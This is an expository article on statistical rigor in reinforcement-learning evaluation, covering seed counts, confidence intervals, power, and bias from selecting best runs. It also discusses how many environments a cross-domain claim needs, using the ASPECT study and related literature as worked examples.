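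$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \bar x \pm t\cdot\text{SE}$$

If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average. More runs shrink the standard error and narrow the interval. They also make the estimate of the standard deviation more precise, but they don't reduce the standard deviation itself.

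The five website agents averaged 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.39 and a standard error of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.05 to just over 1, so five runs give only a very rough estimate. The published figure is 0.53 ± 0.35, which matches a standard deviation calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four.

The multiplier t depends on the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses 1.96, a common choice that is accurate for large samples. With five runs, the correct value is 2.78, and an interval based on 1.96 would contain the true average only about 88% of the time. The table gives the distance from the average to either end of a 95% interval, measured in standard deviations:

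| Runs | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of interval | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval. Halving it again takes roughly another eight runs.

### Reading the error bars in *ASPECT*

Palattuparambil and colleagues report that ASPECT, their method of redrawing unfamiliar objects as familiar ones, collected the yellow duckie in Miniworld 8.40 ± 0.24 times out of ten. The score is an average over five runs, and they describe the 0.24 as a standard deviation.

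It cannot be one if each run's score is a whole number out of ten. Five whole numbers that average 8.4 must add up to 42, and the closest together they can be is 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. For those scores,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.4^2 + 2 \times 0.6^2}{4}} = 0.55, \qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt5} = 0.24$$

The smallest possible standard deviation is therefore 0.55, and the published 0.24 is exactly the standard error. Another entry in the same table fits this reading: the untouched agent picked up the green ball 0.20 ± 0.20 times. One pick-up in one of the five runs would give a standard error of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.45.

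The 95% interval for ASPECT's score is about 7.7 to 9.1. A reader who trusted the label would divide by √5 a second time and get 8.1 to 8.7. Even the wider interval may be too narrow. If an agent had an 84% chance of success in each of ten independent episodes, chance differences between episodes would alone give its scores a standard deviation of 1.16. The five runs varied less than that, either by chance or because they used similar starting positions.

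After brief fine-tuning, the ordinary agent scored 8.00 ± 1.04. ASPECT's lead is 0.4, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{0.24^2 + 1.04^2} = 1.07$$

ASPECT's lead over brief fine-tuning on this task is less than half the lead's standard error, so the claim that it performs better has no statistical support. ASPECT clearly outperforms the untouched policy, which scored 2.80 ± 0.80, by 5.6 (95% interval 3.4 to 7.8).

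The same calculation for all seven target tasks, treating every published ± as a standard error, gives the following:

| Target task | Environment | Lead over brief fine-tuning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object | Minigrid | 2.2 | −0.2 to 4.6 |
| New object | Miniworld | 0.4 | −2.5 to 3.3 |
| Swapped weights | Fragile objects | 3.0 | 0.6 to 5.4 |
| New object, new room | Minigrid | 2.6 | 0.4 to 4.8 |
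| New object, new room | Miniworld | 1.2 | −0.3 to 2.7 |
| Reversed | Minigrid | 5.6 | 3.2 to 8.0 |
| Reversed | Miniworld | 2.8 | −0.9 to 6.5 |

Three of the seven intervals exclude zero, none of them for Miniworld. The intervals are approximate because scores close to ten do not follow a bell curve. ASPECT leads in all seven comparisons, which is some evidence of a general advantage. If several tasks used the same source policies, however, this evidence is weaker than seven independent experiments would provide.

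### When an algorithm beats itself

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on a task in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to run, changing only the run seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test averaged over the whole of training gave p = 0.0016, which means a difference at least this large would appear about 0.16% of the time if there were no real difference.

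This p-value overstates the evidence because neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent. There are also 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look uneven. The experiment shows that results from five runs can be misleading, but not how often.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often this happens. Their opening example compares two groups of five runs on the same running task, labelled "Algo1" and "Algo2". Both are DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, yet "Algo1" beats "Algo2" with p = 0.031. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly tested for a difference between two groups drawn at random. A test with a 5% error rate should find a difference in 5% of these comparisons. With groups of five, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, was wrong slightly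 more often than that. A test based on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, was wrong about 10% of the time. Five runs often don't cover the full range of outcomes, and resampling them adds no new ones.

### Choosing the number in advance

Too few runs can also hide a real improvement. The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, each method needs roughly

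$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies this to a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a three-point gain takes 44 and a two-point gain takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

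Using the two methods' own standard deviations, the formula gives about 280 runs per method to detect ASPECT's 0.4-point lead over brief fine-tuning in Miniworld, and about 12 to detect a two-point lead. With five runs per method, an experiment has 80% power only for very large differences, of about two standard deviations or more.

Colas and colleagues give the example of two versions of DDPG that explore differently. In a pilot with five runs of each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905, and the difference was not significant. If the true difference was as large as it appeared, a one-sided test had a 51% chance of missing it with five runs of each and a 19% chance with ten. They ran ten of each and found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

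If a pilot overestimates the difference by chance, an experiment planned around that difference will have too few runs, so it is safer to plan around the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A small pilot also tends to underestimate the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues show that a plausible error in estimating it from five pilot runs could lead a researcher to plan seven runs when 17 were necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most studies use for their final results.

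Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of runs needed to compare methods. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs every method on the same 50 seeds and averages the differences between runs that share a seed. Pairing halves the number of runs needed if scores from matching seeds have a correlation of 0.5. It doesn't help if the hardware makes runs with the same seed unrelated, as in the Atari test by Agarwal and colleagues.

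In some tasks, a run either learns the task or doesn't. For these, the 50-seed study uses the Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions. If all 50 runs succeed, the interval for the chance that a new run will succeed is 92.9% to 100%. With six successes in six runs, it is 61% to 100%. Aphale and Singh tested the effect of starting episodes closer to success, using six runs per condition. In MultiRoom, the number of successful runs rose from none to six, which is very unlikely to be luck. In DoorKey, it rose from three to six, but an exact test gives p = 0.18, so that result alone would not establish that the method helps.

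### Pooling runs from several games

Agarwal and colleagues looked for ways to draw more reliable conclusions from a few runs per game when a benchmark contains many games. They trained 100 agents per game for each of several algorithms on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games with only 100,000 steps of practice in each. They drew small samples from these runs to see what results a typical paper would have reported. Papers on this benchmark usually compare algorithms by the score on the median game. With that measure, reliably detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement took 100.

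"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. For ten runs on each of Procgen's 16 games, a researcher puts all 160 scores on a common scale, discards the lowest 40 and the highest 40, and averages the remaining 80. This reduces the effect of a few extreme scores, which probably account for much of VIGOR's lead on robot-arm tasks.

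The interquartile mean can hide an agent's failure on entire games, which is a drawback for research on generalisation. If an agent fails completely in three of the 16 games, its 30 zeros all fall in the lowest quarter of scores, which the mean discards, so the summary hardly reflects them. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which shows such failures.

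To attach an interval to the average, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the experiment had, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

On Atari 100k, these intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game, because each calculation used 260 scores, but too narrow with three. For the average score on a single game, bootstrap intervals were still too narrow in many cases with 30 runs. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test for comparisons on a single task, so the two groups' advice is compatible. *Position* (2024), however, finds that intervals for comparisons across a set of environments may need at least 100 runs per algorithm in each environment. The safe number of runs evidently depends on the algorithms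 and on how the analysis weights the environments.

Agarwal and colleagues also re-analysed published results on Procgen, with ten runs per game for six methods. For each pair of methods, they estimated the probability that a run of one would beat a run of the other on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC, which chooses image alterations automatically, had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, which chooses training levels, although UCB-DrAC was supposed to be an improvement. For several other claimed improvements, the probability was between 50% and 70%.

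A value of 60% means that a run of the newer method beats a run of the older one six times in ten. It is not the probability that the improvement is real, and with enough runs a researcher could be nearly certain of such a modest advantage. The measure also doesn't account for the size of each win. At 60%, someone who trains a single agent with the newer method still has a good chance of getting a worse one than the older method would have produced.

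### How choosing the best result inflates it

More runs do not help if researchers report only the best of several measurements. KAGE-Bench tests each agent repeatedly during training, with 128 episodes each time, and records the highest score. Suppose an agent's true test success stays at 0.1 throughout. One test then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{128}} = 0.027$$

The highest of ten independent measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the recorded score would be about 0.14, which is 0.04 too high. With 50 tests during training, it would be about 0.06 too high. Averaging over ten runs does not remove this bias, because the bias raises every run's score.

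Cherepanov and colleagues report maximum scores because test performance can peak at different times in different runs, and they want to measure the best transfer an agent can achieve without depending on an arbitrary stopping point. That aim is reasonable. Taking the maximum biases scores upward, but the bias is small beside their largest effects, and it largely cancels in the difference between training and test scores because both are maxima. It matters more for a low test score itself. An agent with a constant true success rate of 0.07 would have a maximum score of about 0.11 after ten tests, the same as the published figure for filters. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new episodes would remove this bias, but the choice of checkpoint would still depend on the test conditions. A stricter method is to choose the checkpoint on a separate set of levels, or always use the last one.

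Reporting a method's best score from several evaluations has reversed published rankings. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the scores for CURL, a method for learning image features, were the best of ten evaluations during training, while those for an older method, DER, came from the end of training. When they scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

Tuning can inflate a score even more, because it selects among training runs and not only among tests of one agent. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings with one run each, and σ is 0.15 as in the red-ball example, the best run will score about 0.28 above the true average. The results for SUNRISE, another Atari method, used the best of eight settings for each game separately, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues repeated this procedure with DER, varying a setting that had no effect, and reproduced much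 of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

If a researcher compares hyperparameter settings on the test levels, those levels no longer test generalisation, even though the network never trained on them. The researcher can avoid this by tuning on other levels and then retraining the chosen setting with new run seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits such selection by judging each algorithm on the single setting that works best across all the benchmark's environments.

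Agarwal and colleagues argue that when a paper reports the best of ten runs, the algorithm under test is "train ten agents and keep the best", and the ten runs are only one trial of it. A practical user could follow that procedure, which is the argument for reporting the best run, but a fair comparison would repeat the whole procedure several times and allow the competing method ten attempts as well.

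### What extra runs cost

The main argument for using few runs is the computing time they take. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs of one algorithm on over 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. On the full set of Procgen games, comparing two methods with ten standard runs each would take one processor 320 days. A rule requiring 100 runs would exclude most universities from this research. It would also waste computing time when effects are large, such as ASPECT's advantage over the untouched policy, which five runs are easily enough to establish.

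Fast simulators weaken this argument for simple environments. A KAGE-Bench run takes about an hour and a half, so ten more runs on one pair of settings take about 15 hours. *CRAX* (2026), a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports 20 runs in each of eight environments. With three runs, the confidence intervals overlapped for most of training and the order of the methods was unclear. Most of the gain in precision came by the fifth run. With ten runs, the interval extended about 5% either side of the average on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Results on some tasks looked settled after a few runs when they were not, and the interval did not show this. Training in photorealistic houses or with large language models still takes a lot of compute, so fast simulation helps less there.

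Current practice has improved, but unevenly. A 2026 review, *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations*, describes reporting the mean and standard deviation of 5 to 20 runs as standard practice. In a neighbouring field, an audit called *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that the share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has not risen since. Even repeated runs are hard to compare if researchers score them differently. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents, and warn that the same behaviour can receive different scores under different reporting rules.

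Some safeguards take almost no effort. *StructRL* (2026), which trains agents in Minigrid's DoorKey, recorded the seeds, measures and decision rules for each experiment in a file before training, and stored a digital fingerprint of the file so that any later change would be detectable. One part of the study reports all 38 planned runs. *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, a set of teaching slides from the Paris university UPMC, recommends plotting every learning curve when there are fewer than ten. Publishing the individual scores is just as easy. If the *ASPECT* table had listed 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the wrong label on the error bar would not have mattered.

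## How many environments a cross-domain claim needs

More training runs give a more precise score for each environment in a study, but they provide no evidence about any other environment. Palattuparambil and colleagues compared ASPECT with several alternatives, including SF-Reconstruction, which learns scene features that it can reuse when the goal changes. Unlike ASPECT, SF-Reconstruction could practise in the target environment. In Minigrid it collected the unfamiliar purple box 9.0 times in ten, almost as often as ASPECT (9.4). In Miniworld it never collected the yellow duckie, while ASPECT collected it 8.4 times in ten.

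ASPECT's lead over SF-Reconstruction is 0.4 in one environment and 8.4 in the other. Training 50 more agents in each would make these figures more precise, but would not show which is more typical. A researcher who claims that a method works "across domains" is treating the tested environments as a sample of a larger set. The number of environments then limits how well the results support that claim, just as the number of runs limits how well they support a claim about one environment.

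### Treating environments as a sample

Suppose an experimenter compares two methods in E environments drawn at random, with S training runs of each method in each one. The true difference between the methods varies from one environment to the next, with standard deviation τ. Within an environment, the measured difference also varies from one pair of runs to the next, with standard deviation σ. The average over S pairs in one environment then has variance τ² + σ²/S, and averaging over E environments divides this by E:

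$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma^2}{E\,S}$$

More runs per environment shrink only the second term. If τ and σ are both 2 points on a ten-point scale, the standard errors are as follows:

| Environments | Runs per environment | Total runs per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 1.03 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.73 |

Spreading 15 runs over 15 environments instead of three lowers the standard error by 42%, whereas increasing the number of runs to 150 in the same three environments lowers it by only 8%.

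The last design has only one run per environment, so the experimenter cannot tell whether a poor result came from an unsuitable environment or an unlucky run. The experiment estimates the average difference well but gives little information about where the method works. A second run in each environment would allow an estimate of σ and reduce the standard error to 0.63. Setting up fifteen environments also takes far more work than setting up fifteen runs in one.

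As in *CRAX*, extra runs soon bring little benefit, so a few runs per environment is often a reasonable compromise. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) uses the same two-part variance to plan tests of physical robots, with randomly drawn task configurations in place of environments and repeated attempts in place of runs.

The same reasoning applies to levels within one environment. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents in XLand-MiniGrid to pick up a red ball in a room that also held a green key. The study used two networks, one with memory and one without, with 30 training runs for each and 64 test maps. For the network without memory, differences in difficulty between maps caused much more variation than differences between training runs.

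With 64 maps, variation between maps alone makes the 95% interval for success on new maps extend at least 7.4 percentage points either side of the average, however many agents an experimenter trains. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 140 maps, even with unlimited runs. Maps are easy to generate, but new seeds only add levels within the same environment, so a thousand Minigrid seeds still count as one environment in a claim about different simulators.

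### Three environments for ASPECT

ASPECT's lead over brief fine-tuning was 0.4 with the new object in Miniworld, 2.2 with the new object in Minigrid and 3.0 with the fragile objects. These leads average 1.87, with a standard deviation of 1.33. For three environments, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, so the interval is

$$1.87 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{1.33}{\sqrt 3} \;=\; -1.4 \text{ to } 5.2$$

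The data are therefore compatible with no average advantage in environments like these.

An interval calculated only from the variation between runs is much narrower, at 0.7 to 3.1. It supports the claim that ASPECT leads on average in these three environments, but only the wider interval applies to claims about other environments.

More precise measurements in the same three environments would probably not have been enough. Variation between runs accounts for roughly half of the variance among the three leads. Without it, and with the same average, the interval would still include zero, running from about −0.4 to 4.1. Adding two environments would have helped more, because the multiplier falls to 2.78 with five. With the same average and standard deviation, the interval would then run from 0.2 to 3.5.

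ASPECT still shows an advantage over the untouched policies under the stricter calculation. Its gains in the three environments were 5.6, 9.4 and 6.8, which average 7.3, with an interval of 2.4 to 12.1. An interval based on three environments is crude, and the upper end of this one is impossible on a ten-point scale, but the lower end is well above zero.

Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the environments were drawn at random. Palattuparambil and colleagues chose their environments to test different aspects of generalisation, and built the fragile-object task themselves. This is a sensible way to test a new idea, but it probably leaves out cases where the idea fails, such as an object that slips out of the agent's grip. Choosing environments after seeing the results would be worse. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark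 for Reinforcement Learning* points out that this biases the sample towards environments with higher scores.

The leads also depend on how long the fine-tuning lasted, which differed between environments. Longer fine-tuning would have reduced or reversed each lead. The average of 1.87 therefore combines comparisons with three baselines of different strength.

### When everything changes at once

ASPECT's three environments also differed in several features at once:

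| | Minigrid | Miniworld | Fragile objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | image from above | first-person image | 12 numbers |
| Actions | discrete | discrete | continuous |
| Reward | sparse | dense | dense |
| Algorithm | DQN | PPO | SAC |
| Brief fine-tuning | 50,000 steps | 20,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| ASPECT's lead over it | 2.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

ASPECT's lead was 2.2 with the sparse reward and averaged 1.7 with the dense one. This doesn't show that ASPECT is more useful when rewards are sparse, because the sparse-reward agent was also the only one that used DQN and the only one that saw the room from above. The difference could come from the reward, the algorithm, the viewpoint or chance. More Minigrid runs would not help, because they would all have the same combination of features.

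A crossed design separates the features by testing every combination of them. For fetching an unfamiliar object, an experimenter could combine two worlds (Minigrid and Miniworld), two rewards (sparse and dense) and two algorithms (DQN and PPO). Both algorithms can handle the discrete actions in these worlds. This example omits SAC, which Palattuparambil and colleagues used for continuous actions.

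This gives eight combinations. With five runs of each, the experimenter would train 40 source policies and measure each one's success on the new object, once with ASPECT and once after the same amount of brief fine-tuning. The effect of reward density is ASPECT's average lead over fine-tuning in the four sparse combinations minus its average lead in the four dense ones. World and algorithm are balanced between the two groups, so they cannot explain the difference. The experimenter could also use the same 40 policies to compare the worlds and the algorithms and, less precisely, to test whether a sparse reward matters more with DQN than with PPO.

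Forty runs would still cover only one task in each world, so a difference between Minigrid and Miniworld might be peculiar to those two tasks. Four tasks in each world would give 32 combinations and 160 source policies. The experimenter could then calculate the effect of reward density separately for each of the eight tasks and treat the results as a sample, for which the multiplier is 2.36 instead of 4.30. Using only PPO would halve the number of policies to 80. Also cutting the runs per combination from five to two would reduce it to 32, and by the formula above, that would usually do less harm than dropping tasks.

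The tasks would also have to be easy enough to learn with either reward, or some agents would have no skill for ASPECT to transfer.

Reveron-Fonseca shows how an uncrossed comparison can mislead. In the red-ball task, agents with an LSTM, a common type of memory network, succeeded on 84.0% of test maps, compared with 58.9% for agents without memory. The LSTM agents did at least as well on all 30 run seeds, so their lead was not due to chance. But the LSTM network was nearly four times as large, and it could keep track of how many steps had passed. Time matters in this task because each episode stops after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with every step, as it does by default in Minigrid.

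Further experiments trained agents for longer, tested them on 64 new maps, and varied network size and knowledge of the time separately. These are the success rates for networks without memory:

| | Not told the time | Told the time |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 61.9% | 90.7% |
| Network as large as the LSTM | 65.1% | 91.7% |

Telling the agent the time raised success by 27 to 29 points, while enlarging the network raised it by 1 to 3. The LSTM agents reached 95.0%, so at most a few points of their lead could come from remembering what they had seen. Two of these four conditions were added after some results were known, but the effect of knowing the time is far too large for that to matter. The experiment covers one task, and knowing the time may be less useful in tasks where the reward does not depend on it.

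### The same error in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this kind of sampling for decades. In 1973 Herbert Clark called a common mistake in experiments on words the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers treated the people they tested as a sample but analysed the words as if no others existed, then drew conclusions about language in general.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the mistake with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. The first states that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Researchers would nearly always prefer the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. If "chair" produces a strong response for reasons unrelated to being a noun, testing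 more people will only confirm the response to "chair".

In reinforcement learning, training runs correspond to the people and environments to the words. Suppose two methods are equally good on average across all environments, but each does better in some, with τ and σ again equal to 2. An experimenter tests them in three environments, with five runs per environment, and calculates significance only from the variation between runs. The test should report a false difference 5% of the time, but it will do so about 40% of the time. With 50 runs per environment, the figure rises to about 78%, because the extra runs give a more precise estimate of the difference in those three environments, not of the average difference across all environments.

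Westfall and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated brain-imaging experiments. Ignoring differences between stimuli overstated the evidence most when there were many participants and few stimuli. With moderate variation between stimuli, accounting for it reduced the standardised effect by an average of 67% for 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by 17% for 16 participants and 64 stimuli. In a random sample of 100 published experiments, they judged that 63 should have accounted for this variation, and they knew of no ordinary brain-imaging study that had done so in full.

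In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found by simulation that the resulting false positives could, in extreme cases, occur at least ten times as often as intended, or at least half the time for a test with a 5% error rate. Yarkoni later extended the criticism to the rest of psychology in *The generalizability crisis*, arguing that researchers seldom treat tasks or research sites as samples either, even when they clearly mean to generalise beyond them.

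Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) summarise the argument that careful matching can remove much of the problem: experimenters rarely pick words at random, and if they match the words in each condition or swap them between groups of participants, differences between words affect the comparison much less. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to run both methods in the same environments. This removes differences in difficulty but not τ, which describes how much one method's advantage changes between environments. ASPECT and SF-Reconstruction faced the same Miniworld task, and their scores there still differed by 8.4 points.

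Nobody has a list of all environments from which to sample at random, so τ has no exact meaning and an interval across hand-picked simulators is only a rough guide. Researchers can make the claim more precise by naming a family, such as "tasks in Miniworld where the agent fetches a portable object", and sampling from that. The narrower claim also needs fewer environments, because the method's advantage is likely to vary less within the family.

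### How the choice of environments changes the winner

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured how much model rankings depend on which tasks are included. They took scores for about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and averaged each model's scores over every possible group of four tasks. The 70 groups produced six different winners and nearly 60 different top threes.

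They also examined RL Unplugged, a benchmark in which agents learn from recorded data, and compared how seven methods ranked on each task with how they ranked on the whole set. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average was 0.49 for 46 Atari games and 0.54 for nine physics tasks, so a single task typically puts about three-quarters of the pairs of methods in the same order as the full set. Even without unlucky training runs, a paper that used one or two tasks could easily have named the wrong method as best.

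These results do not mean that every small selection is misleading. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, collected published scores for 62 algorithms and searched for the five Atari games that best predict an algorithm's median score over 57. These are typical prediction errors:

| Games used | Typical error in the median score |
|---|---|
| Seven games from the original DQN paper | 38.9% |
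| One chosen game, *Name This Game* | 27.4% |
| Five chosen games | 10.4% |
| Ten chosen games | 7.2% |

One well-chosen game was a better guide than seven chosen informally. *Pong*, for example, is a poor choice because most algorithms reach the maximum score, so it does little to distinguish them. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) likewise uses an algorithm to look for a small group of test sets that preserves the ranking from the full collection.

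Such a search works only where many methods already have scores on the full set, and the five games predict results on those 57 games, not on a new kind of environment. They also poorly predict scores on the games that require the most exploration, where many algorithms do no better than random play. In *Skiing*, an extreme case, the entire score comes at the end, and algorithms that do well in *Ms. Pac-Man* tend to do badly (correlation −0.51). A study of sparse rewards that relied on the five games could therefore miss the differences it was meant to measure.

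Some games, by contrast, are nearly duplicates. *Alien* and *Ms. Pac-Man* were the most closely correlated pair. They have similar rules and differ mainly in their graphics. Counting both as separate environments makes a sample look larger than it is, as does adding ten variations of one maze to a benchmark.

Testing a whole suite can also settle a disagreement that persisted because studies used only a few environments. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark* compared two kinds of exploration noise for DDPG, one drawn independently at each step and one that changes gradually, and found no meaningful difference overall across 28 physics tasks. The gradual noise was ahead in ten tasks, but by a large margin in only one. A researcher who picked three of the 28 tasks at random would have a 28% chance of finding it ahead in at least two, and one who picked them after seeing the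 results could choose three where it was ahead.

### Tuning for each environment

Researchers can also adjust the method to suit the environments. Most algorithms have settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. If a researcher chooses the best settings separately for every environment, each score comes from a different version of the method. Someone with a new environment would have to repeat the search before expecting a similar result. Dehghani and colleagues note that some Atari papers tune on the whole set of games and others tune on each game separately.

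*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, with 250 runs for every combination of settings. Requiring each algorithm to use one setting for all six tasks lowered some scores by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A variant of DQN looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, but with a single setting it did worse than random actions on two of the six.

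Separate tuning also made it harder to rank the algorithms correctly. In simulated papers that used three runs per setting, the reported order for a single task was wrong between 7% and 54% of the time, depending on the task. With 30 runs, it was still wrong up to 22% of the time, because noise in the scores affects which of the dozens of settings looks best.

When all tasks shared one setting, three runs per task were enough to choose it, followed by 250 runs to evaluate it. All 10,000 simulated experiments gave the correct overall ranking. Rankings on individual tasks were less consistent, but the method is not designed to produce them.

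Tuning on a few environments and applying the settings to the rest did not work well here, though it takes less compute than tuning on all of them. When the settings came from two randomly chosen tasks, the overall ranking varied widely with the choice of tasks, even with 100 runs per setting. Two environments were too few for choosing settings, just as they would be for comparing methods.

Palattuparambil and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the default settings of a standard software library for their source policies. The defaults may suit one algorithm or environment better than another, so they don't guarantee a fair comparison, but nobody chose them to favour ASPECT.

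### What a few environments can establish

One environment is enough to show that something is possible. ASPECT's results in Minigrid show that a language model can help an old policy collect an object the policy has never seen, given accurate captions. Testing in 20 more simulators would not make that conclusion firmer. Many large experiments in reinforcement learning are meant to show that something is possible, and it would make little sense to criticise them for failing to sample environments.

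A single environment can also refute a universal claim. SF-Reconstruction's score of zero in Miniworld is enough to reject the claim that methods that adapt well in a grid will adapt equally well in 3D, at least with the amount of practice it received. Hand-picking environments helps here, because three chosen to be as different as possible are more likely to expose a weakness than three drawn at random from a collection of similar mazes.

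A theorem can also support a general claim. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy in every environment that meets the theorem's conditions, so researchers need to check those conditions rather than test a large sample of environments. ASPECT has a theorem too, but it assumes that the swapped image is accurate and that the new object behaves like the old one. Researchers would still need a sample of unfamiliar environments to estimate how often those assumptions hold.

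Claims that a method "usually" or "generally" works are the ones that require many environments. Suppose a method succeeds in every environment tested, and that these are a random sample. The table shows the smallest share of all environments in which it could work and still have at least a 5% chance of such a perfect record:

| Successes | Smallest plausible share |
|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 37% |
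| 5 out of 5 | 55% |
| 10 out of 10 | 74% |
| 15 out of 15 | 82% |
| 29 out of 29 | 90% |

A method that succeeds in all three environments tested could still fail in most environments. Five successes without a failure are just enough to support the claim that it works in more than half of environments, and 29 are needed to support the claim that it works in more than nine out of ten. Procgen has only 16 games, and their shared controls and image size make them more alike than a random sample of environments would be.
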